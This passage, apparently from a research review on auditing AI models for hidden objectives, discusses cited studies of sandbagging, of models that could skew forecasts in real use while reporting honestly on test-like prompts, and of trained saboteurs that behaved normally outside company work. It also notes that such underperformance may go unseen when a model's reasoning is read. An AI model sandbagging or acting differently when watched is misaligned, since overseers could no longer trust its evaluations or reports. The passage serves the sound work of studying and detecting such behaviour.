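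The auditor could read the motive because nobody had trained this model to conceal it. Taylor and colleagues point out that reading a model's reasoning would not have exposed the sandbagging in their study, because their models had learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it. If a model had learned to skew its forecasts in the same way, its reasoning might reveal equally little.

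Many of the experiments in the previous section look like tests, with short case descriptions and penalties stated in points. A model with a hidden objective could report honestly on such prompts and skew its forecasts in ordinary use. Forecasts from real use, checked later against outcomes, would be harder to manipulate this way. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on real company work partly to see whether the audit would produce realistic scenarios. The saboteurs behaved almost normally outside that kind of work, so an auditor without realistic examples would have struggled to tell them from the benign models.

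But a model can also behave differently in tests and in real use without having a hidden objective. Damani and colleagues' best-calibrated model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on other kinds. Both figures come from tests, so the difference is probably due to the unfamiliar questions rather than to the model suspecting it was being tested.
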